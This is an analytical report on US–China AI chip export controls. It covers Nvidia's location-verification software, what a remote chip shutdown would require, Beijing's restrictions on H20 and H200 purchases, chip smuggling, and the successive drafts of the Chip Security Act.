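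The website groups GPUs by site into what Nvidia calls compute zones. If these groups only reflect how the operator registered its servers, they are an inventory record, which CSET did not consider secure enough. A dishonest company could register servers in Shenzhen as a site in Malaysia. Checking signed replies and measuring signal delays would make that much harder. But the service's cryptographic checks currently support only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, so they apparently leave out the H20, a Hopper chip.

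Nvidia later made the service compulsory for some cloud providers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) noted that the change particularly affects businesses in Malaysia and Singapore, which new American rules on remote access to GPUs also cover.

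The software is meant to confirm the identity and location of GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026), and Nvidia will keep sending people to check customers' sites. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, pointed out that Nvidia had not given a start date or said whether the rule applied to equipment already installed. It also said the tool was neither a built-in satellite locator nor a remote shutdown system.

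Fleet Intelligence is not a backdoor, because the operator knows about it and installs it. But Nvidia introduced it as voluntary and within a year made it a condition of business for some customers, without changing the chips. Nvidia can enforce that condition through its control over future sales and partner status, so it needs no hidden function in the chip. Chinese buyers therefore have reason to ask whether an optional monitoring feature will stay optional.

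### What Nvidia reportedly told Representative Foster

Foster, a former chip designer who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, had said in 2025 that the technology for tracking was ready. In an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November 2026, he recalled that Nvidia's representatives had responded to talk of technical safeguards by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the interview was headlined with the claim that Nvidia had "privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling".

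The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that the magazine asked Nvidia in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. The company avoided a direct answer and called diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

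Only Foster has described these conversations. He said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. He also wants the bill to pass, so he has an interest in showing that the industry's objection has no substance.

His account nevertheless fits the other evidence well. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that researchers had already built a rudimentary ping-based prototype for the H100, and that Nvidia had confirmed it was developing location verification based on the delay in communicating with its own servers. It also says chipmakers should be able to add an automated version through a firmware update, without redesigning the chip. Less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia made its software compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

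Foster and the trade association may also have meant different things by "feasible". The bill would accept facility inspections or companies' own attestations as well as pings, so Nvidia could truthfully have said it was able to comply without promising a system that smugglers couldn't beat. Locating chips for operators who cooperate is clearly feasible. Nobody has publicly tested whether the same software would still work if a well-funded owner tried to falsify a chip's location. Some of the many other companies the trade association represents may also find the task harder than Nvidia does.

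### What a remote shutdown would require

A location check only requires the chip to reply, while a remote shutdown has to disable the chip against the wishes of an owner who can restart the server, reinstall the driver or cut the network cable.

Nvidia could already disable the GPUs of an operator who installs its updates. It could sign firmware that stopped a GPU from starting, just as the maker of a home router could disable the router. This would require no new circuit. A careful operator would try the firmware on a single server first, but firmware that worked normally until a set date would pass that trial. An isolated cluster that kept its old firmware would not be affected.

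Stopping a chip at a chosen moment without a new update requires a function that is already present and a way to send it a command. On a connected server, the driver could fetch the command, or someone with the right password could cut the power through the management controller. In an isolated cluster, neither the driver nor the controller would receive anything from outside. A hidden circuit might instead check the data the GPU processes for a secret number. A file containing that number could then trigger the circuit, but someone would have to get the file past the operator and into the cluster.

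Without building anything new, Nvidia could also stop providing updates. The chips would keep calculating as before, so this could not stop a training run already under way. Newly discovered flaws would go unfixed, and newer AI software might eventually stop working on the chips, but an isolated cluster could manage without updates for a long time.

If Nvidia revoked a chip's identity key by declaring its certificate invalid, anyone who asked for remote attestation would reject the chip. A cloud company might lose customers who require attestation before they send confidential data. A laboratory training its own model would be unaffected, because the GPU does not need a valid certificate to run calculations. Revocation would shut the chip down only if Nvidia changed the firmware or driver to require a valid certificate before starting work.

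An expiring licence is the only design that still works when the chip is disconnected. The chip would run for a fixed period or number of calculations, then stop unless it received a new licence with a valid signature. Disconnecting the chip would cut off the usual source of renewals, though the issuer could send licences on a disk to isolated sites it trusted. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs and a check that each licence is valid before the chip can connect.

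For licensing to work, chipmakers would need firmware that does not run without a licence. The chip would need its own tamper-resistant clock or counter, since the operator controls the server's clock and could set it back. It would also need protected memory to record which licences it had used, and a way to block older firmware that lacked the licence check. Some organisation would have to issue licences reliably to every customer, because a failure in its computers could stop GPUs in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue licences without restriction.

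Chips already in China would be hard to bring into such a system. The owner of an H20 could decline the update that added the licence check and keep the old firmware. An expiring licence would therefore work mainly on chips that left the factory with the check installed.

A chip could also combine a licence with a location check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that determines its location and restricts its own operation in places under export controls. IAPS treated remote lockdown as a possible later addition that would require new chip mechanisms. Both are proposals, which suggests that ordinary GPUs did not yet have such functions. The Chip Security Act does not require them either. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page advocating for the bill, quotes text saying that the bill should not be read as requiring a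 "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

### Restrictions that chipmakers have already sold

No engineer has published evidence of a hidden shutdown function in an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and no owner has publicly documented the use of one. The suspicion that the H20 contains one is not absurd, though, because chipmakers have openly sold products that limit how their owners can use them.

Nvidia's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines needs a licence, and it reduces performance if it can't obtain one. The customer can run the licence server on its own premises without an internet connection, and a company that uses its GPUs directly doesn't need this software. From 2023 Intel sold some server processors with features that stayed off until the customer bought a signed licence. That restriction was built into the processor, but it applied only to optional features and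 couldn't turn off the whole chip.

Nvidia's RTX 3060 gaming card, released in February 2021, roughly halved its own speed when it detected that the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. It said that a secure check between the driver, the firmware and the chip would stop anyone removing the limit. In March, the company accidentally released a test driver that removed it on some cards.

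## Chinese guidance against buying Nvidia chips

The CAC never announced a ruling on the H20, but since the summons Chinese officials have kept Chinese companies from buying most of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have. The officials have mainly used private notices, meetings and instructions to customs. Chinese agencies appear to have published none of these orders, so almost everything outsiders know about them comes from anonymous sources in news reports. The choice of which buyers and chips to restrict is still some evidence of motive, because a government afraid of backdoors would choose differently from one protecting its own chipmakers.

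### The H20 and state-funded data centres, August to December 2025

By 12 August 2025, less than two weeks after the summons, the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, by either state enterprises or private companies, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices did not ban the chip, but Jensen Huang later said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

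The CAC's September order to cancel purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D was blunter. The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that regulators had recently asked Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to compare their processors with Nvidia's, and had concluded that the Chinese ones were at least as good as those that US rules then let Nvidia sell in China. In the same week, China's market regulator officially announced a preliminary finding, unrelated to security, that Nvidia had broken antitrust law when it bought Mellanox, a networking company.

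Reports of the autumn's other measures also relied on anonymous sources. In October the *Financial Times* reported that customs officers had stepped up checks at major ports to stop imports of Nvidia's China-specific chips. In November it reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. On 5 November Reuters reported the broadest rule, which required new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters' sources did not say which agency had issued the order.

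### A freeze and then approvals in January 2026

Beijing faced a harder choice after President Trump decided in December to allow sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the performance of the H20. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to a Reuters story in The Standard.

On 7 January the American news site The Information reported that officials had told some companies to pause their H200 orders while Beijing worked out import conditions. One idea was a quota requiring H200 buyers to also buy a set proportion of Chinese AI chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Huang meanwhile told reporters in Las Vegas that purchase orders from Chinese companies would imply Beijing's approval, according to Nusca's *China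 reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026). On 8 January Bloomberg reported that Beijing would soon allow purchases for commercial use but would still bar the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies because of security concerns.

The following week, customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 could not enter China. On 13 January, officials summoned technology companies and told them to buy the chip only when necessary. One of Reuters' sources called this "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was temporary, but they were discussing exemptions for university research.

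The US government formally approved the exports that same week, in a rule that the Federal Register (2026) published on 15 January. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States, to confirm that the chips matched the licence application. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so chips bound for China had to travel through the United States first.

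The laboratory test served American export control, but it also meant the chips would spend time in American hands on their way to a named buyer, which is what interdiction requires. A Chinese official who remembered that the NSA had opened Cisco parcels could worry about tampering even while trusting Nvidia. Nobody has published evidence that anyone tampered with a shipment.

On 28 January, while Huang was visiting China, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s. Its sources later put the total for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent at more than 400,000, with conditions still to be settled. Huang said he had not heard of any approval and that Beijing was still deciding.

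### Few deliveries, and a halt in November

The approvals led to hardly any deliveries for six months. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers by May, but each purchase also needed the consent of China's state planning agency. In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that very few H200s had shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. That month The Information reported that Chinese officials would now let companies apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference.

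In August the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. US licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of those kept off the mainland and told buyers they could use them in Hong Kong. It wanted to support mainland chipmakers, according to the summary in Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. Hong Kong had too few data centres and too little spare electricity to run so many chips. By early November about 600,000 were in storage there, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

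On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which at January's price would be about 89,000 H200s. Kress was standing in for Huang, who had resigned the week before over a relationship with a former executive of a Singapore data-centre company. He returned on 23 November.

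Beijing may have been more relaxed about weaker Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules. Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* quotes two employees as saying that several Chinese customers have also ordered a new chip that Nvidia designed for them and plans to ship in small batches by the end of 2026. Chinese officials may still block a product after companies order it, as happened with the H200.

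### Whether the rules fit a fear of backdoors

If officials mainly feared backdoors, they would put the strictest rules on the military, government offices and critical infrastructure, where a hidden function could do the most harm. They would care little about how good the Chinese alternatives were. The August 2025 notices fit this prediction, and so does the reported plan in January to bar those users from the H200 while letting commercial companies buy it. Beijing had treated Micron similarly, allowing phone makers to keep using its memory chips.

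The order of events fits industrial policy better than fear of backdoors. Under such a policy, officials would block a foreign chip once Chinese companies could supply a similar one and admit it where they couldn't. Regulators told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D after deciding that Chinese processors were just as good, but later let in some of the much stronger H200s for training, where Chinese chips lagged. A backdoor in an H200 would be at least as dangerous as one in a weaker chip, because companies would use the H200 for more valuable work.

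Some of the measures would do almost nothing about backdoors. Buying Huawei processors does not make a data centre's Nvidia chips any safer, so the proposed quota made sense only as a way to sell Chinese chips. The cheaper electricity rewarded the same purchases. Sending H200s to Hong Kong protected Huawei's mainland market, but a model that ByteDance trained there would still be exposed to any hidden functions in the chips. The 30 per cent threshold for state-funded data centres also looks like a way to limit costs, since a hidden function is just as dangerous in a nearly finished building.

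Other measures could reflect either security concerns or support for Chinese chipmakers. The state funds sensitive sites, but it also funds buyers it can easily direct towards Chinese suppliers. Reserving inference for Chinese chips gave domestic manufacturers work they could already do. But a security official might have chosen the same division, because switching off inference chips would interrupt services already in use, while switching off training chips would delay a future model.

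As in the Micron case, Beijing also had reason to fear that Washington would cut off supplies. Stockpiling American chips while building up Chinese production would be one way to prepare, but according to The Information's sources, officials in January wanted to stop companies from stockpiling H200s too early. They evidently cared more about keeping customers for Chinese chipmakers than about holding a reserve.

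Security concerns therefore seem to explain which buyers faced the tightest restrictions, while industrial policy seems to explain how many chips other buyers could get and when. The Standard also raised the possibility that the restrictions were a bargaining tactic, which is hard to rule out because officials changed the rules so often. Even the measures that fit a fear of backdoors are not evidence that officials had found one, since none of the reports mentions a suspicious component in an H200 and a government whose suspicion rested only on motive and legal power would have barred the same buyers.

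### Why companies wanted the chips anyway

Chinese companies kept trying to get Nvidia chips any way they could. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

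Smugglers brought in many of those chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had built a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken out of servers abroad. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). A year later Huang acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers were still getting Nvidia's chips into China. Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026) examines his statement.

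Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be about a million chips, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts each, including their share of the server and cooling. Part of their evidence is that China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers sent to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server, so most of them must have come through other countries. Those linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The trade statistics don't identify the chips inside, so the estimate also relies on the analysts' private data.

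The other route was to rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, often in Southeast Asia. Rented chips supplied roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The Institute for Progress had expected the rented computing power to grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

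Washington closed much of this route on 16 November, when the Commerce Department announced that foreign data centres would need a licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. Kok and colleagues give 19 November as the date the rule took effect, although Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a delay of 90 days. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba warned that it might scale back its planned data centres. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion", according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The rule allowed Washington to cut Chinese companies off from working GPUs without a kill switch, by restricting the data centres that rented the chips to them.

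Companies took these risks because a firm would lose much less from a kill switch than the country would. Without Nvidia chips, a company's next model may come out months late. If Washington disabled the chips, the company's Chinese competitors would lose theirs too, so it would not fall behind them.

The Chinese government has to consider all the losses together. Suppose that each of ten companies has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing all its computing power. If the causes are unrelated, such as fires, the chance that all ten lose it in the same year is 10^−20. If the cause is a kill switch that Washington would use on everyone at once, the chance is 1 per cent. Each company faces the same risk in both cases and has no reason of its own to pay extra for a different chip, but the second case is far worse for China. Washington would also be most likely to use a kill switch during a war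 or another crisis, when the loss would harm China most.

Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips is therefore only weak evidence that they are free of backdoors. Companies that have run thousands of the chips for years could have noticed unexplained traffic, and their eagerness to buy more suggests that they saw nothing alarming, but they would not have noticed a dormant function. Beijing's limits may even have made tampering easier by pushing buyers towards smugglers, since each middleman who handles a server has a chance to alter it.

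### How much of China's computing runs on Chinese chips

Chinese companies supplied about 41 per cent of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025 (1.65 million of roughly 4 million), according to the research firm IDC. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million (55 per cent) and AMD 160,000 (4 per cent). Huawei supplied 812,000 of the Chinese cards and Alibaba's chip unit 265,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia says it had 95 per cent of the market before the American export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

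Production in China is growing quickly. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million high-end AI processors in 2026, 136 per cent more than in 2025. That implies only about 900,000 in 2025, so DIGITIMES must be counting fewer kinds of chip than IDC. DIGITIMES expected low factory yields, scarce high-bandwidth memory and developers' attachment to Nvidia's CUDA software to hold Chinese companies back. SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

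A feature in American chips could therefore reach only some of the chips in China. If every Nvidia and AMD card shipped there in 2025 had contained a location check, the checks would have covered 59 per cent of that year's cards and none of Huawei's. The share of computing power covered could be higher or lower, because the cards differ greatly in speed. Most Nvidia chips already in the country also predate any such requirement, and buyers of smuggled chips have good reason to keep them offline.

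If Nvidia's halt on H200 sales lasts, the American share of new chips will probably fall further unless Beijing allows in the three million RTX Pro 5500 cards. Those cards would outnumber a year's worth of high-end Chinese processors. Location checks could more easily cover the GPUs that Chinese companies rent abroad, but the November rule will end many of those rentals unless Washington licenses them.

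## The Chip Security Act and the American demand for tracking

Nvidia currently decides which foreign customers must run its location software. The Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department a say in that decision by making some check against smuggling a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. The sponsors have rewritten the bill several times since May 2025, and in early December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to attach it to the annual defence bill. No published version requires a kill switch, but the first version, which was the public text when the CAC summoned Nvidia, called for a study of ways to alter smuggled chips.

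### What the first version required

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May with four Democrats, including Bill Foster, and three other Republicans, including John Moolenaar.

Huizenga's U.S. House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in covered chips before export. It covered chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware, 3A090 and 4A090, and some related products. The H200 is in 3A090, but the H20 was below the limits that define these categories, so the bill probably did not cover the H20, the chip that the CAC asked about.

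Export licence holders would have had to promptly tell the department if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Tampering included attempts to disable or spoof the location check. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user.

The department then had a year to study further mechanisms. One was workload verification, or checking what a chip is computing, for example whether it is training a large model. Another was "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing a chip down, limiting it to certain tasks or turning it off. If the department judged any of the mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them within two more years.

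The CAC's complaint about remote shutdown therefore had some basis in the bill, although the sponsors were only proposing to study such methods.

### How the sponsors changed it

By the end of August 2025 Huizenga had a softer draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which doubled the deadline to a year, dropped both of those studies and added a clause about kill switches. It is dated four weeks after the summons and just over three weeks after Nvidia's blog post against kill switches. The sponsors may have been responding to Nvidia, Beijing or both, but the draft gives no reason for the change. It also contains a drafter's unanswered question about the department's files on exported chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

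The most recent public text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June 2026.

| | May 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a check must establish | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
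| Duty to report diversion or tampering | Yes | Yes | Only if the Commerce Department adds one |
| Study of workload verification | Yes | No | No |
| Study of ways to modify smuggled chips | Yes | No | No |
| Clause on kill switches | No | Yes | Yes |

The change in what a check must establish allows methods that do not involve tracking. Under the June 2026 text, an exporter could rely on periodic inspections, a ping-based check, or a statement from an American company that it still controls all its chips. The department could approve other methods and set different rules for different regions and companies. An American cloud provider with a data centre in Malaysia might therefore satisfy the law with a statement, while a less trusted local company had to use ping-based checks.

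The text also covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, which leaves out gaming cards however powerful they are, and it exempts ordinary central processors. The duty falls on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, and not on those that only make them, such as TSMC. The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finalise them. It could waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and harmed national security, provided that its other export powers had not solved the problem.

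The June text weakens the reporting duty by providing that the final rule "may include" one, where the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 used "includes". But the duty could also become broader. Instead of reporting when it had credible information about a diversion, a company would have to report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was legitimate, after a reasonable time for repairs. This would include telling the department about chips that had simply stopped responding.

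*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the act with no legal training, argues that the committee's version is too slow and too gentle. That version allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require any to be unannounced, so a dishonest operator could borrow or move equipment before the inspectors came. Rehman also calculates that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to act. The June text keeps the same inspection terms and timeline.

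### Whether the bill allows remote shutdown

The June 2026 text neither requires nor clearly forbids remote shutdown. One clause begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", then lists mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working in certain places. A similar clause covers location checks that would need physical changes to hardware.

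The text does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, but it may still leave the department free to do so. One clause preserves the department's existing powers under export-control law, and the text also orders a study of "any other method" that the commerce secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. The department may later make improved mechanisms compulsory. A lawyer for Nvidia could reply that Congress plainly did not want kill switches, and that a court would read the open-ended phrases in that light. This is probably the better reading, but a Chinese buyer would have to rely on an American court to adopt it. An explicit ban on requiring kill switches would have settled the matter.

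The department's reports to Congress on these mechanisms may also include classified annexes. Secrecy has an innocent purpose here, since a public list of a tracking system's weaknesses would help smugglers. But with classified annexes, Beijing could not read everything the department told Congress about the checks.

### From committee to the defence bill

The bill did not become law in 2025. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment gave the bill new urgency. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 a week later, on 26 March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

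The bill's supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. Huizenga offered his June text as an amendment to the House version for fiscal 2027. In July the Senate's managers planned to include the bill in their package of amendments, according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The package also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

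The conservative think tank American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to keep all three bills in the final version, but Semafor reported that the Republican White House opposed the bills.

Jensen Huang's brief resignation in November added to the pressure for the bills. AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that American authorities suspect Alice Huang, the businesswoman with whom he had had a relationship, of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Foster and other lawmakers cited the affair in pressing for the bills, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), although it has no bearing on whether location checks work.

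On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the three bills to the defence bill. The final text of the defence bill had not yet appeared and the Chip Security Act was still not law, so the Act's wording could change again.

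### The case for tracking

Supporters' first argument is chip smuggling, and the evidence for it has become hard to dispute. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer reported, but he has since acknowledged the smuggling to the Senate.

A typical scheme uses a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to about 10,000. The exporter's documents can be in order, because the crime happens after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security has too few staff to visit many buyers, so it may never learn that the chips have gone. If the chips were pinged weekly, a failed ping would alert the bureau within days.

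Supporters also argue that this is a small intrusion. A ping reveals nothing about the model the chip is running or the data it is processing. The argument is fair for the ping but weaker for the bill as a whole, which would also let the department record who is using each chip and require companies to supply the information.

Another argument for tracking is that it could allow more exports. The May 2025 text said that checks might permit "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to American partners. A Malaysian data centre that could show every month that its chips were still there would be a safer customer than one that had only promised to keep them. If Washington rewarded such customers with faster licences, honest buyers would have a reason to want the checks. The June 2026 text asks the department for recommendations on this but guarantees buyers no benefits.

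Some supporters have a commercial interest. The start-up Lucid Computing, for example, sells location checks for AI chips, and a legal requirement would bring such firms customers who now have little reason to pay. Their assurances that the technology is ready therefore deserve the same caution as Nvidia's warnings about it.

### The industry's case against

The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility and common standards before Congress legislated. The later drafts gave them much of this, including public consultation, a cost assessment and a longer deadline. Under the June 2026 text, the first requirements are limited to what the department's study recommends.

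In March 2026, the association still called the requirements untested. That is a fair description of pings, but the bill also permits other methods, which weakens the objection. If pings proved unreliable in some country, the department could require inspections there instead.

The industry's better argument is that foreign customers may prefer chips without an American tracker even if they don't suspect a kill switch. A ministry in Indonesia or Saudi Arabia might dislike Washington keeping a register of its computers. If enough buyers felt that way, they would turn to Huawei, whose chips carry no American checks, and the United States would lose the sales and the ability to see where the world's AI chips were. The Information Technology Industry Council, which also represents Nvidia, similarly argues that the chip bills could make American companies less competitive.

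The CAC's summons is evidence that tracking proposals can damage trust even before they become law. It is weaker evidence that the proposals reduce sales, because Beijing was already steering companies towards Chinese processors for other reasons. Buyers elsewhere have few alternatives for now, since Chinese manufacturers can't make enough advanced chips even for their own market. The risk to American sales will grow as Chinese production increases.

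Nvidia has also undercut the argument by making its own monitoring software compulsory for many foreign cloud companies, evidently without expecting them all to leave. However, Nvidia can relax its own programme if customers object, which it couldn't do with a federal law.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

While Congress debated open tracking, US authorities were already tracking some shipments in secret. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters, which published its report on 13 August 2025, that the authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips they thought likely to end up illegally in China. Five others, who work in the server trade, said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips.

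The trackers were usually in the packaging, but one source described a 2024 shipment in which some were inside the servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme. Reuters could not establish how often investigators had used the method, but smugglers evidently took it seriously. Court papers in a case prosecutors had brought that month quoted a message telling someone to search servers carefully for a tracker.

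The sources were anonymous, but there were seven of them, and the court papers fit their account. Hidden trackers are also an old tool for investigating illegal exports, so the story is not surprising. It is considerably better supported than the claim that the H20 contains a backdoor.

A tracker of this kind reports the position of a box but does not read from the server or control it, so it is not a backdoor as defined earlier. The operation still closely resembles the NSA's interdiction of Cisco's routers, and in at least some cases the manufacturer again apparently did not know about it. The main difference is that the NSA's implants gave the agency access to the buyer's network.

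The practice has a good defence, since investigators chose suspicious shipments and police commonly track smuggled goods this way. An honest buyer would have had little to fear from a tracker in a cardboard box. But a buyer who found one inside a server could not easily tell whether it only reported its location, and would have good reason to wonder what else the government had added.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, responded within days with a commentary accusing the United States of turning the chip trade into a "surveillance game". The story about the trackers had appeared eight days after Nvidia promised that its chips contained no spyware. Nvidia's statement could still be true, since the trackers were not part of its chips, but it would have been much less reassuring to a Chinese customer worried about being watched.

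### An open tracker that works for one side

Unlike a tracker hidden in a server, the location check in the Chip Security Act would be required by a public law, and Chinese officials can read every published draft, so the check would not be a backdoor.

In August 2025 the social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV described Foster's bill as a plan to make American companies put "backdoors" in export-controlled chips. Both this description and the CAC's earlier notice blurred the distinction between open and hidden functions, which matters when judging Nvidia's honesty. They were right, however, that the checks would serve the US government.

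The June 2026 text is meant to detect chips illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", a term that includes China and every other country under an American arms embargo. The owner of a smuggled chip in Shenzhen would gain nothing from answering a ping truthfully. The result could help American prosecutors charge the seller and help the Commerce Department cut off the buyer's other suppliers.

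The Chip Security Act's text does not exempt chips sold legally to China, so an H200 that Washington had licensed for Alibaba would also need some form of approved check. Beijing would hardly welcome American inspectors in Alibaba's data centres, and the text states that some countries' laws on data privacy and storage may require a different approach. The remaining option might be regular pings from a Chinese company's computers to a server that the US government trusted.

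The bill would also require the checks only for chips outside the United States. American companies could train the world's most powerful models on chips that never had to report their location, while their competitors abroad would be subject to location checks.

An inspector checking compliance with an AI agreement could use the same ping. It would work equally well for confirming that a thousand chips were still at a site China had declared and for proving that someone had smuggled them there. The two uses would differ only in who receives the result and what they may do with it. If the Bureau of Industry and Security has spent several years using pings to enforce export controls, a Chinese official who hears "location verification" in a treaty negotiation will reasonably ask whether the bureau would see the results.

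Rehman wants to require the department to record where every exported chip is, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. They probably could, since a verifier needs to know how many chips exist and where they went. But Beijing would be looking at records that American officials had compiled to keep chips out of China, and would have no comparable records of the chips in American data centres.

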